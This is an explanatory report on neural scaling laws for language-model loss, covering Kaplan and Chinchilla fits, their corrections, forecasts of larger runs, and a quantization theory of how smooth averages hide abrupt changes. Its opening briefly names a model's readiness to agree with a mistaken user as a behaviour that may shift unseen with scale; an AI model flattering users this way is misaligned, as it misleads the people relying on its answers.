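# Neural scaling laws for aggregate loss, and the changes in model behaviour they can hide

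## Loss, averages and scale: what the terms mean

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a neural network's error to the network's size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the computing power used to train it. The best-known curves describe language models, the networks behind chatbots. For these models, the error is an average, over a large sample of text, of how badly the model predicts what comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that this average falls along simple curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers have since used such curves to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

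Users, though, see a model's individual answers rather than its average loss. The model's arithmetic, its command of a less widely spoken language and its readiness to agree with a mistaken user may each change at a different rate while the average loss falls smoothly. Working out how much the loss curve reveals about these changes takes both experiments and calculation. The calculation is short, and the experiments are hard to understand without it.

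### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", treat each word as one token, and suppose that two models, A and B, give the words that actually follow these invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability (A) | Loss (A) | Probability (B) | Loss (B) |
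|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The dog | chased | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The dog chased | the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The dog chased the | cat | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Mean | | | 2.26 | | 2.26 |

The loss on a token, short for cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token as the next one in the text. It is measured in nats. The loss is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

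The aggregate loss is the average loss over a sample of held-out text, which is text not used in training. In the example, it is 2.26 for both models, which doesn't show that B does better on "dog" and worse on "chased".

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, here about 9.6. A model with that perplexity is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 9.6 equally likely tokens. Both figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin, in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), recommend perplexity mainly for comparing models with the same tokenizer. To compare models across tokenizers, researchers often use bits per byte, which is the total loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes.

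Loss also depends on how much preceding text the model can use for each prediction. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using a large version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its perplexity on one test set was 19.44 when the text was split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped so that most predictions had at least 512 tokens of context. In nats, the loss fell from 2.97 to 2.80 without any change to the model. That is slightly more than the reduction Kaplan and colleagues' curve gives for doubling a model's parameters, which multiplies the loss by 0.95. Loss figures from different set-ups are therefore a poor basis for a scaling curve.

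The loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. *Large Language Models* describes this practice, which is usually called teacher forcing. Writing new text also requires a rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities, and the choice of rule can change the output considerably. In the chapter's example with four candidate words, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that sharpens the distribution before a token is drawn, raises that to 0.95 but doesn't change the loss, which is calculated from the model's ordinary probabilities.

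Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's preferences between alternative answers. The scaling laws discussed here describe the loss in pretraining.

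### Parameters, training tokens and computation

"Scale" can mean any of three quantities. The number of parameters, N, is how many adjustable numbers the network contains. The number of training tokens, D, is how many tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Training computation, C, is how many arithmetic operations training uses.

Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximation that relates training compute, C, to the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D: C ≈ 6ND. Running the network forward on one token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is therefore about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

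The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in its context. In the forward pass of a network of standard shape, the ratio of this extra computation to the 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. The ratio is small for the 1,024-token contexts of 2020. At a width of 8,000 and a context of 96,000 tokens, the omitted computation would be as large as all the computation the formula includes.

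Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the shortcut against a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Their paper also supplies a worked case. Chinchilla, their own model, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

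Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), so the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives a training compute of 5.0 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Fuller counts give 5.76 or 6.3 × 10²³, and errors of 10 or 20 per cent are not unusual. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on far fewer tokens, and the two models used similar amounts of compute. A claim that something "improves with scale" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is meant. There are also two conventions for counting N. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The difference is slight for large models but considerable for very small ones.

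### Power laws, straight lines and the floor

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "The capital of France is" there is little doubt about the next word. After "Her name was" there is a lot, and a bigger network does not remove it. The part of the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor is the irreducible loss, and the rest is reducible. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, write the law accordingly, with x for whichever measure of scale is varying:

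L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, x₀ is a fitted constant and α is the exponent. The second term is the power law. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies that term by a fixed factor, however large x already is. With an invented floor of 1.70 nats, and an exponent of about 0.097 so that each tenfold increase in scale leaves 80 per cent of the reducible loss:

| Scale | Reducible loss | Total loss |
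|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 2.11 |

On linear axes, the curve drops steeply at the left edge and is then almost flat. The last tenfold increase takes up nine-tenths of the width and lowers the loss by 0.10. On log-log axes, equal distances represent equal factors, and the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α. The total loss is a curve that flattens towards the irreducible loss, falling by 7.4 per cent over the first tenfold increase and 4.6 per cent over the last. Kaplan and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss, with no constant term, and noted that the trend would have to flatten before reaching zero.

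Plotting the reducible part of the loss requires an estimate of the floor. In theory, the floor is the entropy of the text, its average unpredictability given what came before, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats as strictly a property of the data. Researchers estimate it by extrapolating a fitted curve. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value for language from the largest models of 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 nats per token with their own data and tokenizer.

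*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how uncertain the loss floor can be. The best reference model in the paper, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638 bits per byte on short contexts, and the extrapolated floor is 0.593. The paper tries floors between these two values, so Kimi's reducible loss on that sample could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.044 bits per byte.

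Much can still change when the loss is near its floor. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict images, then trained them further to classify images. The classification loss kept falling as model size increased, even after the prediction loss had begun to level off.

### The average and its parts

Sort the tokens of a sample into groups in any way at all: by language, by topic, by difficulty. The aggregate loss is then a weighted mean of the group losses,

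L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₖℓₖ

where each weight w is the group's share of the tokens and the weights add up to 1. At the finest grain every token in its context is a group of its own, and this is the form that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, start from: add up the token losses and divide by their number. The identity holds by definition, for every model and every text.

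Whoever assembles the sample chooses the weights. In Chinchilla's training mixture, 45 per cent came from a collection of web pages and 1 per cent from Wikipedia. Losses can also differ widely between groups. On the Pile, a public collection of varied English text, Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.337 bits per byte on computer code to 1.111 on mathematics problems.

Now suppose that 99 per cent of the tokens improve with scale, from 3.00 to 2.80 nats, while the remaining 1 per cent get worse, from 3.00 to 3.50. The new mean is

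0.99 × 2.80 + 0.01 × 3.50 = 2.772 + 0.035 = 2.807.

The aggregate loss has fallen by 0.193 nats, and perplexity from 20.1 to 16.6, but the small group's perplexity has risen from 20 to 33. If that group had improved as much as the rest, the mean loss would have been 2.800, so its worse performance adds only 0.007 nats to the mean. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

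The small group's loss would have to rise by 19.8 nats, to 22.8, before the mean stopped falling. At that loss, the model would be giving the right token a probability of about one in eight billion. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss less than half as large. So no plausible worsening in a group this small could turn the aggregate curve upwards while the other 99 per cent improved by 0.20 nats.

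### Four ways to conceal a change

1. Opposing trends cancel. Half of a sample is news and half is verse. A larger model's loss is 0.1 nats lower on the news and 0.1 higher on the verse, and the mean stays exactly where it was.

2. A rare case carries too little weight. A model goes from guessing the opening hours of one village library to being nearly certain of them. The tokens in question are a handful among billions, and the mean moves in a decimal place that nobody prints.

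3. Many jumps at different points add up to a smooth curve. Imagine that a model either has a country's capital or lacks it, and that each capital arrives suddenly, at a model size of its own. The loss on any one capital drops like a step. The mean over some two hundred of them goes down in two hundred small steps, which on a plot of normal size look like a slope.

4. The quantity is not part of the loss at all. This can happen with internal structure: two networks give identical probabilities on every sum in the sample, though one carries digits and the other looks up memorised answers. It can happen with generated text, where a model may get stuck repeating a phrase of its own that no human-written sample contains. And it can happen through post-training, when an assistant learns to refuse certain requests after its developer has already recorded the base model's loss.

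Opposing trends, rare cases and scattered jumps all affect the losses of individual tokens. A researcher who keeps those losses can regroup them to recover what the mean hid, if the models are close enough together in scale to show a jump as a jump. Regrouping can't recover a quantity that the loss never measured. To study that, researchers have to examine the network's internals, have it generate text, or test the finished assistant.

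In this report, "hide" means only that the average loss does not determine the loss of each group within the sample. It does limit them somewhat. Since no loss is negative, a group's mean loss cannot exceed the overall mean divided by the group's share of the sample. With an overall mean of 2.807, the mean loss on half of the sample cannot exceed about 5.6. For 1 per cent of the sample, the limit is about 281, which is too high to be useful.

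When the average loss falls smoothly, the losses that make it up may also each fall smoothly. Henighan and colleagues found something like this for individual images, where the loss scaled with model size in the same way as the average over all images, and they expected other kinds of data to behave similarly.

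## Scaling-law experiments: what was fitted and how well it predicts

### Error against data in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, made one of the first broad measurements of how error falls as the training set grows. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covers machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For every shard they searched for the network size with the lowest error on a fixed validation set, and in most cases for good training settings too. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

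On log-log axes the errors fell along nearly straight lines in all four fields, but the slopes differed widely. The last column of this table is calculated from the exponents, on the assumption that each line continues:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Language modelling, characters | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
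| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | First guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | First five guesses all wrong | −0.488 | 4 times |

The minus sign means only that error falls, and later authors usually drop it. Hestness and colleagues put the usual range at −0.07 to −0.35, which leaves out their own figure for five guesses. The two image rows give different exponents for the same kind of network on the same photographs, so how fast the networks improve with data depends on which mistakes the researcher counts. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and theories of scaling have to explain why the real ones are closer to zero.

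The straight line covers only the middle of the curve, which Hestness and colleagues call the power-law region. The small-data region comes before it. In that region, image networks trained on fewer than about 25 images for each of 1,000 classes did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to end in an irreducible-error region, where more data no longer helps, but they reached it only on toy problems, so it was still a prediction for real tasks.

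Their most striking result is that better network designs shifted the loss curve, but nothing they tried made it steeper. For predicting words, they compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, two designs that read text in sequence and carry a memory forward, and found exponents that agreed to within about 1 per cent. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four raised the loss by 1.5 per cent and did not change the slope. Switching to a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, lowered the loss curve for predicting characters by about 5 per cent, again with almost no change in slope.

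There are two reasons for caution. Both language designs were recurrent networks, so the comparison was narrow. Also, when results on the largest shards drifted above the expected line, Hestness and colleagues searched harder for good training settings until the word models landed on it or just above. This was sensible, since a bad setting can spoil a large run, but because they used the line to guide their search, the final match is weaker evidence for it.

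### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues turned to the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their three laws are:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law assumes that the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The law for N applies to models trained on ample data until they have almost stopped improving. The law for D applies to large models whose training stops before they begin to overfit, or learn quirks of the training text that don't help on new text. The law for C assumes the best model size for each compute budget.

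For a model with 500 million parameters, dividing 8.8 × 10¹³ by the parameter count gives 176,000, and the predicted loss is 176,000^0.076, or 2.50 nats. With a billion parameters, the quotient is 88,000 and the predicted loss is 2.38 nats. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Because the exponents are so small, halving the loss would take about 9,100 times the parameters or, by the law for C, about a million times the computation, if the fitted laws held that far.

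What happens when parameters and data are both limited? Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint law:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. (The constants differ slightly from those above because this was a separate fit.) If data is unlimited, the second term in the brackets vanishes, and going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.76 to 2.32 nats. With only 220 million training tokens, the second term dominates and the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 3.28 to 3.22. The law fitted well except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens. To avoid a growing penalty, Kaplan and colleagues advised roughly five times the data for every eightfold increase in parameters.

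"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a network's shape affects its loss much less than its size does. A very wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. By the law for N, changing the number of parameters roughly 1.5-fold has the same effect. That is small compared with a range of six orders of magnitude, but it could matter to someone paying for the larger model. Shape had this weak effect within the Transformer family. LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones, so the effect of changing the design varied with a token's position.

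The finding most relevant to what an average can hide is that loss on other kinds of text fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution as models grew. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on their collection of web pages, then measured loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a large general scrape of the web. Loss was higher on these texts than on the training distribution. They call the gap "roughly constant" in their summary and describe it as growing very slowly in a plot caption. Two models with the same loss on the web pages had about the same loss on the other texts, even when one was a large model partway through training and the other a smaller model at the end of its training.

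If that held for every kind of text, a single curve would be enough to predict all the others, and the average would hide nothing about groups of text. But each of these four collections is a broad average over thousands of subjects and writers. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports gaps that do change with scale, for instance between varieties of English. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* addresses the more general problem of finding a function that converts loss on one dataset into loss on another.

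Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the straight lines at the upper end of their range. Lower down, the compute curve had a lump where the best network changes from one layer to two, and they left one-layer networks out of that fit. But their laws could not all hold indefinitely. They recommended spending extra computation mostly on bigger models, so data would grow slowly, and at some point the law for C would predict a lower loss than the law for D allows with so little data. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10²³ operations) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. Within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla with not much less computation than that.

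### Chinchilla and the best size for a model

Scaling-law studies disagreed about how to divide extra computation between model size and training data. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice reduces the computation needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale, and by a factor of four at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

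Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best size by three methods. They trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They also fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

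L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on finite data. Minimising the total loss for a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND gives a best model size proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The three methods gave a as 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

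Published exponents can look inconsistent because they depend on whether the fit includes an irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 for compute when they fit no irreducible loss. In the Chinchilla formula, which includes one, the reducible loss at the best allocation of compute falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.155 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. This exponent is about three times as large, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible loss.

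Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, a larger model trained on less text with a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, but they warned that it may have seen some of the test text because it was trained on so much more text. This is less of a concern for their exam results. On multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51, the same in 2 and lower in 4, including formal logic and college mathematics. Despite Chinchilla's lower loss, an automatic classifier found almost no difference in how toxic the two models' freely generated text was.

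Chinchilla's success shows that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best size. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales. They also noticed a slight curvature in their data, which suggested that the best size might be even smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a network makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same long schedule for every model, so a model evaluated partway through still had a high learning rate, and its loss was higher than if the schedule had matched the shorter run. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

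Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. Using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, they reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then changed one part of the recipe at a time. These are the exponents for the best model size on two datasets:

| Recipe | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
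|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the final layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction should be compared with 0.88, Kaplan and colleagues' figure before they corrected for batch size, rather than the better-known 0.73 they got afterwards. Leaving out the final layer understates the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. That is longer than some small models should have trained in total. Changing the learning-rate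 schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected was the cause of the discrepancy, moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and the experiment in the last row reached their exponent with no learning-rate decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They applied the Chinchilla formula to small models, counted parameters without the embeddings as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and got an exponent close to the one Kaplan and colleagues reported. They attribute more of the discrepancy to this counting at small scale than Porian and colleagues do, but both analyses support the Chinchilla exponent and trace much of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted at small scale.

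The Chinchilla formula had problems of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from a published plot, reading each loss from the colour of its point. They refitted the formula and got different constants. These are the two sets of constants applied to Chinchilla itself:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
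|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cost of 70 billion parameters, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Cost of 1.4 trillion tokens, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 3 per cent, but the estimated loss due to finite data falls by almost half. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too soon. Their paper also rounds the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious partly because the original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, which would take some 600,000 training runs to obtain.

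The refit lowered the formula's estimate of the best ratio from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported and which they used. It also changed how the ratio varies with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), which stays constant only if the two exponents are equal. For each tenfold increase in computation, the ratio rises by 22 per cent with the original constants but falls by only 6 per cent with the refitted ones, close enough to constant for most purposes.

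*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the corrected ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it costs less to run.

### Forecasts of unseen runs

Porian and colleagues' results also show that a good fit is weak evidence that an exponent is correct. R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for. On RefinedWeb, R² was 0.999 for the exponent from the faulty recipe and 0.997 for the exponent from the corrected recipe, so a researcher choosing by fit alone would have picked the wrong exponent. A better test is to predict the loss of a run that was not used in the fit, preferably a much larger one.

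The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a large body of its own code, excluded from the training data, shortly after the training run began and without using partial results. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and plots the result, but gives no figure for the error. It also omits GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

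The Marin team has since run a more open test with Delphi, a family of models it trained to a common recipe. The team published its forecast before the result was known. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 300 times as much computation as the forecast did. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law for C, loss falls by about a quarter over a 300-fold increase, so the forecast could have been off by much more.

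The team then tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The run achieved a lower loss, so the forecast was too high.

Other recent papers report prediction errors more fully. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts loss from scale, the quality of the training text and how often that text repeats. It was tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters and mixtures of data that were not in the fit, and its error averaged 0.15 per cent, with a maximum of 0.96 per cent. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the Chinchilla approach to models of particle collisions. Its five test models used up to 113 times the computation of the largest run in the fit, and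 the largest error was 0.66 per cent. This result suggests that the method's success doesn't depend on some peculiarity of language.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the 221 Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the loss of the larger runs. A power law was off by 1.34 per cent on average, and a curve that bends on log-log axes was off by 0.79 per cent. This is consistent with the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed.

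| Forecast | Reach beyond the fit | Error in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | At least 10,000 times the computation | No figure published |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters (Marin) | 300 times the computation | Within 0.2% |
| *InfoLaw* | Up to 7 billion parameters, new data mixtures | Mean 0.15%, worst 0.96% |
| Particle collisions (*Predict before you train*) | Up to 113 times the computation | Mean 0.26%, worst 0.66% |
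| Chinchilla's larger runs (*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*) | From at most 4 billion parameters to more than 4 billion | Mean 1.34% (power law), 0.79% (curved) |

These forecasts are good, but stating their errors as percentages of the total loss makes them look somewhat better than they are. Most of a large model's loss is an irreducible constant, which can be predicted without a scaling law. Under either version of the Chinchilla formula, a 1 per cent error in Chinchilla's total loss would be about 8 to 13 per cent of the part that training can still reduce.

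Even when a forecast of average loss is accurate, the loss on small groups of text can differ from what was expected. At an average loss of 2.5 nats, a half-nat error on 1 per cent of the tokens changes the average by only 0.2 per cent.

### When the forecasts hold

All of these forecasts depend on keeping most things fixed. Researchers normally extrapolate within one family of models, which *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) describes as models that share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in size and amount of training. A law fitted to web text does not reliably predict the loss of a model trained on a different mixture unless the mixture is one of the law's inputs, as in *InfoLaw*.

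The training recipe must also suit every model size. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss considerably for small runs but only marginally for large ones. Poor tuning of small runs therefore makes the fitted curve too steep, so extrapolating it predicts too low a loss for large runs. To address this before forecasting, OpenAI built training methods that behave predictably across scales, and Marin fixed a rule that converts each compute budget into a model configuration. Their results show what a disciplined developer can predict about its own next model, but not that an outsider could do the same for a model with an unknown recipe.

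Predictions also get less accurate further from the fitted runs, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 6 per cent after a 300-fold extrapolation and 10 per cent after a 10,000-fold one. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to this error, and omitting that term can cause a much larger one. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models, and a pure power law fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, adding a third constant cut the average error from 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one version of the family and from 22 per cent to 10 per cent for the other.

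Published successes may also overstate how well scaling laws predict, since developers have little reason to publicize forecasts that failed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Forecasts registered in advance, like Marin's, are the best protection against selective reporting, but there are still few of them.

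### The warning in the 2020 paper

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They warned that the smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as steady growth in an economy's total output does not show which technologies are behind it.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Kaplan and colleagues likened their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to most of the details of its molecules. They hoped for a theory that would derive the scaling laws from the behaviour of a model's parts, as statistical mechanics derives the laws of thermodynamics from the behaviour of molecules.

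The temperature of a gas at equilibrium fixes how the speeds of its molecules are distributed, so someone who knows the average knows a great deal about the parts. An economist can't infer comparable detail about next year's inventions from a growth rate. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements on books and Wikipedia looked more like the gas. They gave no example that resembled the economy, and only raised the possibility that a capability might appear without visibly changing the loss.

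## Theory: how a smooth average can arise from abrupt parts

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that average loss falls smoothly because it combines a very large number of small, sudden improvements. A few lines of algebra lead from this idea to a power law. The same algebra also relates the exponent for data to the exponent for parameters, so the theory can be tested against published measurements.

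### A list of skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered sequence or recalling a particular fact. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.

Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Every network therefore works through the same list in the same order, and a bigger network or a larger dataset only gets further down it. The remaining assumption is about how quickly usefulness declines along the list. The share of predictions that use quantum number k is

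p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 1, the second quantum comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. With α close to zero, the tenth comes up about a tenth as often as the first. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow roughly this pattern, known as Zipf's law.

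### Adding up the unlearned tail

Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on that prediction by s nats. A network with the first n quanta has already made those savings. Its reducible loss comes from the predictions that need the quanta it lacks:

L_n − L∞ = s × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

For large n, the sum of k^−(α+1) over all the remaining k is close to the area under the curve beyond n, which is n^−α / α. So

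L_n − L∞ ≈ s × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1)).

Everything except n^−α is constant. The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent α.

The same formula explains why the steps are invisible. Learning the nth quantum removes a fraction α/n of the reducible loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for parameters, 0.076, the thousandth quantum removes less than a hundredth of one per cent. There are also very many quanta. At that exponent, about 7 per cent of predictions depend on the first quantum, but a network that had learned a million quanta would still lack those needed for a third of predictions.

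The reduction in loss per token doesn't have to be the same for every quantum. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network without the right quantum can predict only from how common each token is, so learning a rare quantum reduces that loss more than learning a common one. The loss curve is then a power law with an extra term containing log n, and is still nearly straight on log-log axes when n is large.

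### Exponents for parameters and for data

To get a law for parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times the parameters then holds ten times the quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

Scaling with data is different because each further quantum is rarer than the last. Assume that a network can learn a quantum only if at least τ examples use it. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k examples that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, n, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into n^−α gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

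With α = 1, for example, a network with ten times the parameters would learn ten times as many quanta, but one with ten times the data would learn only 3.2 times as many. The exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1) if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The theory thus predicts that the data exponent equals the parameter exponent divided by one plus itself. For Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, the prediction is 0.076/1.076, or about 0.071. Here it is beside the measured values from four fits:

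| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, separate laws | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
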